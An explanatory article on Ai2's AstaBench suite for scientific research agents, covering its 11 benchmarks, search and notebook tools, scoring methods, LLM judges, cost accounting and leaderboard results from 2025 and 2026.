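# AstaBench, Ai2's benchmark suite for scientific research agents

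## What AstaBench is and what it asks an agent to do

AstaBench is a suite of 11 benchmarks, with 2,404 problems in total, that measures how well AI agents can assist with scientific research or carry it out themselves. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a Seattle non-profit that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen founded in 2014, released it on 26 August 2025. Ai2 also runs Semantic Scholar, a database of more than 200 million scientific papers, and AstaBench's search tools extend that database.

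Ai2 announced the benchmark in *Asta* (2025), along with the Asta research assistant and a kit of agents and tools for developers. The assistant finds papers, summarises literature and analyses data, though at first only selected partners could use the data analysis. Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues describe the benchmark in full in *AstaBench* (2025), which they posted to the preprint server arXiv that October. The paper was later an oral presentation at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine-learning conferences.

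### Agents and judges

An agent here is a program in which a language model takes repeated steps, using tools such as a search engine or a place to run code, until it submits an answer. Bragg and colleagues tested 57 agents from 22 classes, where a class is a single design that can run with different language models.

ReAct is the simpler of two general agent designs that recur throughout the results. The model receives the task and a list of tools, writes some reasoning, and calls a tool. The program adds the tool's output to the conversation and calls the model again, until the model calls a "submit" tool or reaches 100 steps. Most models average under 12 steps. ReAct's instructions are generic and were written without knowledge of AstaBench.

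Smolagents Coder follows the same loop but acts by writing Python. Every tool is available to it as a Python function, so it can run ten searches and merge the results in one step, while ReAct would have to make each search as a separate call. Neither design is specific to science, so they show roughly what a language model can do with the tools and little else.

A program can check whether code passes a test or whether a multiple-choice answer is right, but it can't easily assess whether a literature review covers the important points. AstaBench grades that kind of work with an LLM judge, a language model that usually compares the answer with a rubric listing what a good answer to that problem must contain. According to the paper, six of the 11 benchmarks use LLM judges, and ordinary programs grade the other five, which hold 1,132 of the 1,918 test problems. The technical launch post, Ai2's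 *AstaBench* (2025), is less exact and gives the impression that a judge grades every problem.

### Five faults in earlier benchmarks

Ai2 was building its own science agents and found that it could not use existing benchmarks to compare them fairly with other developers' agents. Bragg and colleagues list five faults in those benchmarks and describe how AstaBench's design addresses each one.

The most basic problem is the lack of shared tools. If two agents search different collections of papers, one may win only because its collection is better. AstaBench therefore supplies its own literature search and its own environment for running code. Cost is a related problem. An agent can often raise its accuracy by attempting a task many times and taking a majority vote, which costs more money but doesn't show greater skill. AstaBench's leaderboard therefore shows cost next to score. Few earlier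 suites did so; the paper names Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) as an exception.

Task formats were another obstacle. Some suites tied their tasks to one agent, and others had instructions so incomplete that developers had to rewrite them before a new agent could attempt the tasks. Each AstaBench task comes with full instructions, the tools it needs and a standard way to submit, so agents that weren't built for the task can still attempt it. According to the paper, most evaluations also compare a new agent with only a handful of others. Ai2 published code for 16 agent classes and tested 22 classes. HAL had more agents, 113, but they came from only 10 classes. Nine of the 22 classes are Ai2's own science agents, so the institute wrote both the benchmark and many of the entries.

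The remaining fault is that benchmark problems rarely come from real use, because the companies that hold usage data keep it private. Ai2 could draw on logs from its own public products, and the paper's abstract says the suite includes "many problems inspired by actual user requests". That claim is too broad, since AstaBench gets only partial credit on this point in the paper's own comparison with other suites, for its literature tasks.

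Only two of the five literature benchmarks use product logs. For ScholarQA-CS2, Ai2 took 8,000 queries from OpenSciLM, a question-answering demo that it hosts, filtered them down to clear requests in English about computer science, and picked 100 by hand. PaperFindingBench combines logged queries with queries from two older research datasets and some that Ai2 wrote. Ai2 favoured logged queries on which its own search agent had done badly, which makes PaperFindingBench harder than everyday use. The two benchmarks make up 367 of the 1,918 test problems, so at most 19% of the test comes from product logs.

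AstaBench's format, a single request with a single final answer, is also narrower than real use. Wiggers (2026) reports in *Open-sourcing AstaBrief, the fast report-generation model in Asta* that scientists give Asta a lot of context and many constraints, and that many come back later to the reports it produced. Ai2 has said it plans further benchmarks for collaboration with people.

### The 11 benchmarks

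The benchmarks fall into four categories, and the table gives the number of test problems in each. Developers can use a separate set of 486 validation problems while building an agent.

| Benchmark | Category | What goes in | What must come out | Field | Test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaperFindingBench | Literature understanding | A search request in plain English | A ranked list of papers with supporting passages | Computer science | 267 |
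| LitQA2-FullText-Search | Literature understanding | A detailed research question | A ranked list that includes the paper holding the answer | Biology | 75 |
| LitQA2-FullText | Literature understanding | The same kind of question, with answer options | The letter of the right option | Biology | 75 |
| ScholarQA-CS2 | Literature understanding | A broad research question | A long report with citations | Computer science | 100 |
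| ArxivDIGESTables-Clean | Literature understanding | A set of papers and a table caption | A table comparing the papers | Mixed | 100 |
| SUPER-Expert | Code and execution | A task and a link to a paper's code repository | The result of running the experiment | Computer science | 45 |
| CORE-Bench-Hard | Code and execution | A published paper's code and data, with questions about its results | A file of reproduced results | Mixed | 37 |
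| DS-1000 | Code and execution | A coding question and an unfinished Python program | The missing code | Computer science | 900 |
| DiscoveryBench | Data analysis | One or more datasets and a research question | A hypothesis that the data support | Mixed | 239 |
| E2E-Bench | End-to-end discovery | A research idea and detailed steps for testing it | A report, code, a log of the work and other outputs | Computer science | 40 |
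| E2E-Bench-Hard | End-to-end discovery | The same, with generally harder ideas | The same | Computer science | 40 |

The sizes are very uneven. DS-1000 supplies 900 test problems, nearly half of the total, and it is the benchmark furthest from research as such: its problems are routine programming questions from the website Stack Overflow, which its makers altered so that models could not simply recall them. CORE-Bench-Hard has 37 problems, so a single extra success moves an agent's score there by 2.7 percentage points. The headline figure of "2,400+ problems" therefore says little about how precisely AstaBench measures any one skill. (The overall score does not count each problem equally, as the section on the leaderboard explains.)

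The problems are also spread unevenly across fields. The paper describes its coverage as broad but "weighted towards CS", and by the table's labels, 1,392 of the 1,918 test problems (73%) are in computer science. This is an undercount, because the literature tables are labelled "mixed" even though 94% of the papers in them have a computer science tag. Most of the variety comes from DiscoveryBench, where meta-science (the study of research itself) and sociology make up about two thirds of the problems, and from CORE-Bench-Hard, where social science and medicine problems outnumber those in computing. No benchmark is devoted to physics or chemistry, and an agent can do every task entirely on a computer.

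AstaBench introduced four of its benchmarks: PaperFindingBench, ScholarQA-CS2 (which builds on an older dataset), E2E-Bench and E2E-Bench-Hard. Three more, ArxivDIGESTables-Clean, SUPER-Expert and DiscoveryBench, adapt earlier work by Ai2 researchers. CORE-Bench-Hard, DS-1000 and the two LitQA2 benchmarks come from outside Ai2. The LitQA2 benchmarks share one set of questions from the research organisation FutureHouse.

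Ai2 changed several of these tests, so a score on AstaBench's version may not match a published score on the original. It kept only 85 of LitQA2's 199 questions because its search index had the full text of the relevant paper only for those. It also dropped the CORE-Bench-Hard problems that need a graphics processor, leaving 37 of 45.

One SUPER-Expert problem asks the agent to run an experiment on choosing prompts for a small language model, using the original researchers' code from GitHub. The agent has to download the code, install its dependencies, fix whatever breaks, and report the numbers. To save time, it loads only the first ten rows of each part of the dataset, so the problem tests only whether the agent can get unfamiliar code to run. For CORE-Bench-Hard, Ai2 uses the version that removes the saved results and the script for running the analysis, and the agent must work out how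 to regenerate the results. A DiscoveryBench problem provides data from a long-running American survey, with dozens of columns on income, savings, schooling and body weight, and asks whether people who value the present more than the future have a higher body mass index. No column measures that preference directly, so the agent has to find a proxy in the data.

### The search tools, the date cutoffs and the notebook

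For literature tasks, AstaBench gives agents a tool called the Asta Scientific Corpus, which Ai2 says has more than 225 million papers and 2.4 billion citation links. An agent can search by topic, title or author, look up a paper's details, and list the papers that cite it. It can also search for passages inside papers, but only in the about 12 million whose full text is indexed.

The corpus can hide everything published on or after a chosen date. The cutoff is 1 June 2025 for PaperFindingBench, 1 May 2025 for ScholarQA-CS2, and 17 October 2024 for the two LitQA2 benchmarks. In the table-building task, the agent can instead search only the papers that the problem lists. Without a common limit, an agent with a larger or more recent index would find more papers, and its better search engine would look like better reasoning. Correct answers also change as new papers appear. An agent tested in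 late 2026 with an open search engine would find work that did not exist when Ai2 built the problems, so comparing its score with one from 2025 would be unfair.

However, a cutoff limits only what the tool returns. A language model trained after these dates may have later papers, or even the benchmark problems, in its training data. Ai2 acknowledges this risk and has said it will write new problems based on knowledge too recent to be in that data.

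For tasks that involve code, the agent gets a computational notebook, where it can run Python and system commands in separate steps. Variables and files persist between steps, so the agent can load a dataset once and use it in later steps. By default, the notebook returns a timeout message if a step runs for more than five minutes. The notebook runs in a sandbox isolated from the machine that runs the test, but code inside it can call the literature tools.

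### One search problem from prompt to answer

Bragg and colleagues print in full a sample problem from PaperFindingBench, a request for research on "a clustering-based efficient attention mechanism within Transformer models". The Transformer is the network design behind most current language models, and attention is the step that compares each word of a text with the others. This step takes a lot of computation for long texts, and one way to reduce it is to group similar words and compare them only within their groups.

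The agent receives this request within longer instructions to find as many highly relevant papers as it can, while keeping efficiency in mind, and to submit no more than 250. If the user plainly has one known paper in mind, such as "the BERT paper", the agent should return only that one. This rule exists because the benchmark mixes three kinds of request without labelling them. Some describe a topic, as this one does, some point to a single paper, and some set conditions on publication details, such as papers from a 2024 conference that cite a particular earlier work.

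A ReAct agent would probably begin by searching the corpus for a phrase close to the request. It would read the papers and passages returned, all from before June 2025, and then try other wordings, since a relevant paper might use "routing" or "hashing" instead of "clusters". It might then look up which papers cite the best papers it found. The model determines how long the search continues.

Asta Paper Finder, Ai2's specialised search agent, gives the model much less discretion. It rewrites the request in several ways, searches with each version, and has a language model judge every paper it finds. It then follows citations forwards and backwards from the good ones and writes new queries based on relevant papers whose wording is very different from the request. It stops when it has enough strong matches or has judged too many candidates.

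Every agent submits its results as a list in JSON, a standard text format with labelled fields, with the most relevant paper first. Each entry gives the paper's Semantic Scholar number and a short passage, copied word for word, that shows why the paper fits. For topic requests like this one, the LLM judge decides relevance from the submitted passage rather than the whole paper, so an agent that finds the right paper but quotes the wrong paragraph can lose credit for it.

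The wording of the instructions also affects scores. In October 2025, Ai2 released AstaBench 0.3.1, which changed the instructions for the two paper-search benchmarks to match the scoring more closely. General agents then scored better on PaperFindingBench, while the effect on LitQA2-FullText-Search was mixed, and the cost of running them roughly doubled on both. Asta Paper Finder's results didn't change because it already overrode that part of the instructions. The figures in the August launch post predate the change and those in the October paper include it, so their search scores come from slightly different tests.

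## How literature, coding and data-analysis answers are graded, and what agents scored

AstaBench scores every benchmark from 0 to 100, but what a score means depends on the benchmark. A 78 on DS-1000 means 78% of the agent's programs passed their tests. On PaperFindingBench, an agent that found every relevant paper could still score well below 100, because Ai2 deliberately uses a high estimate of the number of relevant papers.

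The table shows the 2025 results from Bragg and colleagues alongside scores from 2026. The ± figures are 95% confidence intervals, which account only for variation between problems. GPT-5 and o3 are OpenAI models from 2025, and Asta v0 is Ai2's combined agent, which identifies the type of task and passes it to a specialised agent. The 2026 scores come from the SAIL Model Team's *Scientific Agentic Intelligence via a Science-Aware Loop*. It introduces SAIL, a small model for research tasks, and compares it with 14 other open-weight models (ones anyone can download and run).

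| Benchmark | Best 2025 score | ReAct with GPT-5, 2025 | Best open-weight model, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaperFindingBench | 39.7 ± 3.1 (Asta Paper Finder) | 26.4 ± 3.9 | 40.8 (GLM-5.2) |
| LitQA2-FullText-Search | 90.7 ± 6.6 (Asta Paper Finder) | 82.7 ± 8.6 | 88.0 (GLM-5.2) |
| LitQA2-FullText | 82.7 ± 8.6 (ReAct with GPT-5) | 82.7 ± 8.6 | 95.2 (Agents-A1) |
| ScholarQA-CS2 | 88.7 ± 1.2 (Asta Scholar QA with tables, o3) | 79.8 ± 3.5 | 87.9 (GLM-5.2) |
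| ArxivDIGESTables-Clean | 42.9 ± 3.7 (Asta v0) | 29.4 ± 3.7 | 35.2 (SAIL) |
| SUPER-Expert | 41.1 ± 12.9 (ReAct with GPT-5) | 41.1 ± 12.9 | 46.7 (GLM-5.2) |
| CORE-Bench-Hard | 56.8 ± 16.2 (ReAct with o3) | 45.9 ± 16.3 | 78.4 (GLM-5.2) |
| DS-1000 | 78.0 ± 2.7 (ReAct with GPT-5) | 78.0 ± 2.7 | 80.6 (DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 and Hy3) |
| DiscoveryBench | 33.7 ± 5.1 (ReAct with o3) | 30.5 ± 4.8 | 44.5 (MiMo-V2.5-Pro) |

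The SAIL team gives no confidence intervals and doesn't name the agent design that ran the models, so small differences from the 2025 scores mean little. Its comparison also leaves out closed models, so the best agents of 2026 may well score higher.

### Paper search

PaperFindingBench uses two scoring rules. The first applies when a request points to one known paper or sets conditions on publication details. Ai2 knows the full set of right answers to these requests, and the score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of submitted papers that are right) and recall (the share of right papers that the agent submitted). F1 equals 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It stays close to the lower of the two, so an agent that finds few of the right papers scores low even if all the papers it submits are right.

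Nearly three quarters of the requests describe a topic instead, and nobody has a complete list of the papers that fit. For these, the LLM judge checks each submitted passage against a set of weighted criteria, and the score is the harmonic mean of two other numbers:

- **nDCG** (normalised discounted cumulative gain) measures the order of the results. The usual formula divides the relevance of the paper in position *i* by log₂(*i* + 1), adds up the results, and divides the sum by what the best possible order would give. It equals 1 when the most relevant papers come first.
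- **Estimated recall** is the number of relevant papers found, divided by an estimate of how many exist. To get the estimate, Ai2 ran several versions of its own Paper Finder with a very lenient threshold, pooled the results, and multiplied the count by a factor between 2 and 10. Smaller pools got larger factors because they were less reliable.

Suppose an estimated 40 relevant papers exist and an agent finds 12 of them. Its recall is 12/40 = 0.30. If its nDCG is 0.80, it scores 2 × 0.30 × 0.80 / 1.10 = 0.44. Ranking those papers perfectly would only raise the score to 0.46, while finding 24 relevant papers with the same nDCG would raise it to 0.69.

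The multiplier also caps the score. An agent that submitted exactly the papers in Ai2's pool would have a recall of at most 0.5 and a score of at most 0.67. With a multiplier of 10, the limit would be 0.18. Ai2 added this margin to allow for papers Paper Finder had missed, but no one knows how many there are. Asta Paper Finder's score of 39.7 therefore doesn't mean it missed 60% of the literature.

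It is harder to say whether the benchmark is fair to other developers' agents. The same estimate applies to every agent, so it gives Paper Finder no obvious advantage by itself. Ai2 preferred requests that Paper Finder had handled badly, which counts against that agent. But where Paper Finder did find good papers, Ai2 preferred requests on which removing any of the agent's components made the results worse, which favours Paper Finder's design. The judge's method is also very similar to Paper Finder's own filter, which splits a request into weighted criteria and checks each candidate against them. This similarity may help Paper Finder pick papers that the judge will accept. Ai2 checked the judge's criteria by hand for a fifth of the topic requests and found that they needed little correction, but that check didn't cover the estimates or the choice of requests.

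Paper Finder's lead also came partly from the wording of the instructions. In the August 2025 launch post, Bragg and colleagues reported that it scored "over double its closest rival", a ReAct agent. The October change to the instructions didn't affect Paper Finder, so that rival must have scored below 20. With the new wording, ReAct with GPT-5 reached 26.4, and Paper Finder's score was about 1.5 times as high. At least a third of the original gap therefore came from instructions that didn't match the scoring. The remaining 13-point gap is still well outside the confidence intervals.

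By October 2026, GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had matched Paper Finder at 40.8. SAIL, which has less than a twentieth as many parameters as GLM-5.2, scored 33.3.

The two LitQA2 benchmarks are graded without a judge. In the search version, an agent gets credit only if the target paper is among its first 30 results; another paper that reports the same finding doesn't count. Paper Finder found the target paper for 68 of the 75 questions and ReAct with GPT-5 found it for 62, and their confidence intervals overlap. Ai2 also ran Paper Finder on all 199 original questions, although it had the full text of fewer than half of the target papers. It found 64.3% of the target papers, compared with 62.8% for PaperQA2, an earlier FutureHouse agent that had the full text of all of them.

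The multiple-choice version measures accuracy, but the 2026 scores on it look unreliable. The top score of 95.24% doesn't match any whole number of correct answers out of 75, so the SAIL team probably left some questions out of the count, perhaps ones the model failed to answer. LongCat-2.0, another model in the comparison, scored 93.75% on this version but found the target paper for only 8% of the search questions. It may have known many of the answers already, because LitQA2 has been public since 2024.

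### Long reports and review tables

For ScholarQA-CS2, an LLM judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, assesses each report on four measures, and the score is their average:

- **Citation recall** is the share of claims that their citations fully support. A claim gets full credit if the agent supplied a supporting quote from a cited paper, and half if the judge has only titles to go on.
- **Citation precision** is the share of citations that support their claim at least partly, again with half credit where there is no quote.
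- **Answer relevance** is the share of paragraphs that help to answer the question.
- **Answer coverage** is the share of the rubric that the report covers. The judge gives each item 0, 1 or 2 points, and essential items count twice as much as useful ones.

One sample rubric is for a question about how AI hallucination (confident but false output) is linked to AI bias. It has five essential items, such as defining both terms, and four useful ones, such as giving real examples. A report that covered all the essential items but none of the useful ones would get a coverage score of 5/7, or 0.71.

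Asta Scholar QA, Ai2's report-writing agent, scored highest, with 88.7 for its version with tables. The commercial tools Elicit and SciSpace Deep Review followed with 85.5 and 84.6. OpenAI Deep Research scored 79.4, no better than ReAct with GPT-5. Bragg and colleagues attribute the top three tools' lead to the citation measures.

These measures depend heavily on whether a product supplies quotes. Perplexity's research tool doesn't return quotes through its API, so it could get at most half credit on two of the four measures, which capped its overall score at 75. It scored 67.3. A scientist who wants to check sources quickly may agree with this penalty, but it has little to do with how good the report's content is.

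The citation check also has a serious gap, because the judge doesn't confirm that a cited paper exists or that a quote appears in it. Ai2 discarded quotes from systems without access to real literature, since those systems would probably have made them up. For every other system, an invented quote that fitted the claim would get full credit. A high citation score therefore shows only that the claims match the quotes supplied.

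Ai2 built the rubrics from the answers of systems that it was testing. A language model extracted key points from ten systems' reports and grouped them into rubric items. A system whose points helped to shape a rubric may satisfy it more easily, and a good point that none of the ten systems made earns no coverage credit. *Improving Attributed Long-form Question Answering with Intent Awareness* (2026), which uses the benchmark to test another method, calls the rubrics "human-verified", but in the procedure that Bragg and colleagues describe, people checked the questions rather than the rubrics.

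Ai2 tested for this bias by rebuilding the rubrics five times, each time without one of five leading systems. Coverage scores fell by an average of 2.5 points for Asta Scholar QA, Elicit and SciSpace. They fell by less than one point for OpenAI Deep Research and Perplexity, which could be chance. Coverage is a quarter of the total, so a 2.5-point fall lowers the overall score by about 0.6 points. That's too little to explain the gap between Asta Scholar QA and ReAct, though it could matter when comparing two tools that score within a point of each other. With rubrics from only four systems, the average fall was 5 points, so drawing on more systems reduces the bias.

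Ai2 also compared the scores with the judgement of experts, who ranked sets of three answers drawn from six systems. Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones, was 0.467 between the two rankings of the systems, meaning that the experts and the benchmark agreed on the order of 11 of the 15 pairs. Without Elicit, which the experts consistently disliked, tau rose to 0.800, or nine pairs out of ten. But Elicit was one of the benchmark's top scorers, so leaving it out hides the kind of disagreement that the comparison should reveal. The experts also judged flow and organisation, which the four measures don't cover.

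On individual answers, the benchmark's scores matched the experts' preferences 68.1% of the time when those preferences were clear. None of the four measures did better than 63.5% alone, so averaging them helps. Agreement can be much higher when a judge only picks the better of two reports. Ai2's *AstaBrief-8B* describes a report-writing model, released in October 2026, that the institute trained on such comparisons. The LLM judges that made the comparisons agreed with people 95% of the time. The reports were different, so this isn't a direct test of ScholarQA-CS2, but it suggests that an LLM judge's reliability depends a lot on what it has to decide.

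The 2026 open-weight models have caught up with the specialised tools here. GLM-5.2 scored 87.9 and SAIL 86.5, compared with 68.6 for the model SAIL was built on. None of them contributed to the rubrics, so if anything the coverage measure slightly understates their coverage.

Review tables remain much harder. For ArxivDIGESTables-Clean, a language model turns each cell of the agent's table into a sentence, and an LLM judge checks how many statements from the published table follow from those sentences. This measures only recall, so there is no direct penalty for wrong cells. The score also depends on choosing the same columns as the published table. One sample problem asks for a comparison of nine papers on five unnamed dimensions, and a sensible column that the published table lacks would earn no credit. Ai2 removed tables with columns that were trivial or impossible to fill in from the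 papers. The best score in 2025 was 42.9, from Asta v0, and no open-weight model in the 2026 comparison came close to it.

### Code

Ordinary programs grade the coding answers. This avoids the doubts about LLM judges, though it can be too strict. On SUPER-Expert, the agent's reported results have to match those of an expert the benchmark's makers hired to solve the same problem. The results are often a set of numbers, such as a model's accuracy or its loss (a measure of error). Agents apparently get partial credit on problems with several numbers, since a score of 41.1 doesn't correspond to a whole number of problems out of 45.

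SUPER-Expert's instructions let the agent make "arbitrary assumptions" where the task leaves out details. An agent could make a reasonable assumption that differs from the expert's, run the experiment correctly, and get no credit because its number is different. Some failures may be defensible answers, although Bragg and colleagues don't estimate how many.

CORE-Bench-Hard checks the values an agent reports after rerunning a paper's analysis. Every 2025 score on it corresponds to a whole number of problems out of 37. DS-1000 runs the agent's code against a test written for each problem. Passing is good evidence that the code works, but the test can't cover every input.

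The first two benchmarks are so small that their scores are very uncertain. If an agent solves a share *p* of *n* problems, the 95% confidence interval is roughly ±1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). ReAct with GPT-5 solved 17 of the 37 CORE-Bench-Hard problems, or 45.9%, so the interval is about ±16 points. On DS-1000, which has 900 problems, the agent's score of 78.0 has an interval of ±2.7. Halving an interval takes four times as many problems, so CORE-Bench-Hard would need about 150 for an interval of ±8.

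ReAct with o3 solved 21 CORE-Bench-Hard problems, four more than with GPT-5, and this is weak evidence that o3 is better at the task. (All the agents attempt the same problems, so comparing them problem by problem could detect smaller differences than the intervals suggest.) Larger gaps do hold up. On SUPER-Expert, ReAct scored 41.1 ± 12.9 with GPT-5 and 16.3 ± 9.6 with o3, and those intervals don't overlap. GPT-5-mini, a smaller and cheaper model, scored 34.6 ± 13.2, which the benchmark can't distinguish from GPT-5. (The text of the AstaBench paper gives 37% for GPT-5-mini, but its tables give 34.6.)

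The 2025 paper called coding and execution "far from solved". Progress since then has been uneven. In 2026, GLM-5.2 solved 29 of the 37 CORE-Bench-Hard problems, eight more than the best 2025 agent. That is about the smallest difference that can be distinguished from chance on a benchmark of this size. Its score of 46.7 on SUPER-Expert is well within the interval around GPT-5's 2025 score. The best score on DS-1000, 80.6, has also barely changed.

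### Data analysis

On DiscoveryBench, an LLM judge compares the agent's hypothesis with a reference hypothesis, usually taken from the published study that used the data. It separately scores the context in which the hypothesis holds, the variables it involves, and the relationship between them, each from 0 to 1. For a question about how urban land use affected the spread of introduced plants in Catalonia, the agent has to identify the right setting, choose suitable data columns to measure land use and plant invasion, and correctly describe how one depends on the other.

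The final score is the product of the three scores, so it can be much lower than any of them. An agent that gets 0.7 on each ends up with about 0.34. Scores of 1, 1 and 0.2 give only 0.2, and a zero on any part gives zero overall.

The best score in 2025 was 33.7, from ReAct with o3. Because this is an average, the agent could have been mostly right on nearly all the problems, or completely right on a third and useless on the rest. The difference matters to a researcher, but it only shows in the three separate scores for each problem.

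The reference answers are another source of uncertainty. Data-analysis experts verified them, but researchers can often analyse the same data in several defensible ways, and an agent that reaches a different, well-supported conclusion would score badly. The judge is also an old model, a January 2024 preview of GPT-4, and Bragg and colleagues report no comparison of its scores with human scores.

Specialised design made no visible difference in data analysis. Asta DataVoyager, Ai2's data-analysis agent, scored 31.1 ± 5.0 with o3, slightly below the much simpler ReAct with the same model. In 2026, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro scored 44.5, outside the interval around the best 2025 score. The next best model in the SAIL team's comparison was SAIL itself at 37.5, and GLM-5.2, which led on most of the other benchmarks, scored 37.2. Most 2026 models therefore remain close to the 2025 level, and nobody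 appears to have explained why MiMo-V2.5-Pro is an outlier.

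## How the leaderboard combines scores and counts cost

An AstaBench leaderboard entry has two main numbers, a score out of 100 and a cost in dollars per problem. Both are averages over very different tasks, so two agents with similar numbers can be good at different things.

### From a run to a leaderboard entry

A developer starts by running the agent on all 11 benchmarks with one command, a thin layer over Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source framework for testing AI models. The command records which version of the code produced the results, and by default it stops if the code has changes that aren't saved in the project's version history.

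When an agent calls its models through Inspect, Inspect automatically logs how many tokens each model reads and writes during the run. Tokens are word fragments, the unit in which companies price language models. According to the software instructions from Bragg and colleagues, an agent built on another library may need extra code to report its usage, and its cost figure leaves out any usage it doesn't report.

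After the answers are graded, a second command combines the grades into category and overall scores and converts the token counts into dollars. This step uses agent-eval, a toolkit that Ai2 also offers for building leaderboards for other benchmarks. The developer then uploads the logs through a web form and chooses two labels.

The first label describes openness. An agent can have open code and open model weights, open code with a closed model, closed code that other programs can call, or closed code that people can use only through a website or app. The second label describes tools. "Standard" means the agent used only the tools supplied with each task. "Custom interface" means it used its own tools but kept to the same date-limited papers and the same kind of code environment. "Fully custom" covers everything else.

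At the top of the 2025 table, ReAct's tools are labeled "standard" and Asta v0's are labeled "fully custom". Asta v0 has that label partly because Ai2 had not yet built its end-to-end research agent into the test framework and graded the agent's saved outputs instead. The two agents' results are therefore not the controlled comparison that the standard tools were meant to allow.

### What the dollar figure includes

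AstaBench reports cost because agents can improve their accuracy by making repeated attempts, which costs more. Suppose an agent chooses correctly between two answers 60% of the time. If it makes five independent attempts and submits the majority answer, it will be right 68% of the time, at five times the cost. A table of scores alone would show the eight-point improvement but not the added cost.

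To turn tokens into dollars, agent-eval uses a frozen copy of the price list from litellm, an open-source library for calling different companies' models. Agents tested before and after a price cut therefore get the same rates. If Ai2 updates the copy, it recalculates every entry's cost, so the leaderboard can show a different cost from the paper for the same run.

The cost calculation includes cache discounts, which are large for agents. An agent like ReAct resends the whole conversation to the model at every step, so most of the input is repeated text, which many companies charge less for. Suppose a model costs $1 per million tokens of new input, $0.10 for repeated input and $10 for output. A task with 100,000 new, 200,000 repeated and 10,000 output tokens would cost $0.10 + $0.02 + $0.10 = $0.22. Without the discount, it would cost $0.40.

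The leaderboard's cost figure excludes discounts for requests that can wait, such as overnight batches, so users who can wait might pay less than it shows. It also excludes computer hardware and the work of building the agent. Bragg and colleagues acknowledge that Asta v0 took much more engineering than ReAct. Some closed products, including Elicit and SciSpace, have no cost figure, so readers can't judge whether their scores were worth the cost.

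At launch, the leaderboard did not show reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it answers and affects both score and cost. General agents ran at "medium" effort, while the effort of specialised agents varied. Bragg and colleagues said in August 2025 that they were working on adding this setting to the leaderboard.

### The overall score

The overall score is a macro average, which agent-eval computes by averaging the benchmark scores within each category and then averaging the four category scores. The table shows this for the two highest-scoring agents of 2025. Its last row shows the difference between the two agents in each category divided by four, which is that category's contribution to the gap in overall score.

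| Agent | Literature | Code | Data analysis | End-to-end | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asta v0 | 62.2 | 47.6 | 33.2 | 68.8 | 53.0 |
| ReAct with GPT-5 | 54.6 | 55.0 | 30.5 | 36.1 | 44.0 |
| Contribution to the gap | +1.9 | −1.9 | +0.7 | +8.2 | about +9 |

About eight of the nine points in Asta v0's lead over ReAct come from end-to-end research tasks, where Asta v0 cost $12.57 per problem and ReAct cost $0.49. In the other three categories, Asta v0 averages 47.7 at $0.34 per problem, and ReAct averages 46.7 at $0.25. Based on the category confidence intervals, that one-point difference could easily be due to chance. Asta v0's lead therefore depends on how reliable the end-to-end scores are, which the next section examines.

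The macro average keeps DS-1000, with its 900 problems, from dominating the overall score, but it creates other imbalances. DiscoveryBench accounts for a quarter of the overall score because it is the only benchmark in its category. Each end-to-end benchmark counts for 12.5%, each coding benchmark for 8.3%, and most literature benchmarks for 6.25%. The two LitQA2 tests share the same questions, so each gets half the weight of the other literature benchmarks, or about 3.1%. One end-to-end problem affects the overall score as much as 34 DS-1000 problems.

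A user may reasonably prefer different weights. For example, a biologist who wants help finding papers would learn more from the literature scores than from an average in which DiscoveryBench counts as much as all five literature benchmarks combined.

The cost column is a macro average too, so Asta v0's $3.40 isn't what a typical problem cost. Multiplying each benchmark's cost by its number of problems gives about $1,350 for the whole test, or $0.70 per problem. The 80 end-to-end problems accounted for three quarters of the total. The same calculation gives a total of about $330 for ReAct with GPT-5.

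### How much each extra point costs

The leaderboard plots score against cost and marks the Pareto frontier, the agents that no other agent beats on score at the same or lower cost. The table lists the main points on the 2025 frontier. The last column shows the increase in cost from the row above divided by the increase in score.

| Agent | Score | Cost per problem | Cost of each extra point |
|---|---|---|---|
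| ReAct with GPT-5-mini | 31.6 | $0.04 | – |
| Smolagents Coder with GPT-5 | 37.5 | $0.13 | 2 cents |
| ReAct with o3 | 39.4 | $0.16 | 2 cents |
| ReAct with GPT-5 | 44.0 | $0.31 | 3 cents |
| Asta v0 | 53.0 | $3.40 | 34 cents |

(ReAct with Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, is also on the frontier. It scored only 21.9 but was cheaper than GPT-5-mini by a fraction of a cent.)

The last step is about ten times as expensive per point as the one before it, though this partly reflects Ai2's choice of Asta Panda as the end-to-end agent in Asta v0. Panda plans a project and then carries out the plan step by step. Another Ai2 agent, Asta CodeScientist, scored about four points lower on end-to-end tasks and cost a quarter as much. With CodeScientist in Panda's place, Asta v0 would have scored about 52 overall at roughly $1.04 per problem, but a frontier shows only the best of the combinations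 that someone has tried.

It also doesn't account for uncertainty. The confidence intervals for Smolagents Coder with GPT-5 (± 2.5) and ReAct with o3 (± 2.6) overlap, so a rerun could plausibly reverse their order.

An agent can be expensive to run even when its model has a low price per token. ReAct with Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's cheaper models, scored 15.3 at $0.71 per problem. GPT-5 scored nearly three times as high for less than half the cost. Bragg and colleagues explain that weaker models often take more steps or get stuck in loops. On E2E-Bench, the Gemini agent cost $2.40 per problem and scored zero.

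### Asta v0 and specialised agents

Asta v0 is mostly a switchboard. It compares the text of each task with examples from the validation set and passes the task to the agent that handles the closest match:

| Task | Agent that does the work |
|---|---|
| Paper search | Asta Paper Finder |
| Long reports | Asta Scholar QA with tables, using Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Review tables | Asta Table Synthesis, using o3 |
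| SUPER-Expert | Asta Code, using GPT-4.1 |
| DiscoveryBench | Asta DataVoyager, using o3 and GPT-4o |
| End-to-end research | Asta Panda, using Claude Sonnet 4 |
| CORE-Bench-Hard, DS-1000 and LitQA2 multiple choice | ReAct, using o3 |

If the chosen agent produces no answer, Asta v0 tries the next closest match, up to three attempts in all. It sent every validation problem to the right agent, but this was probably easy because problems from the same benchmark share much of their wording. A scientist's own request wouldn't include AstaBench's instructions, so the result is weak evidence of how well the routing would work in a product.

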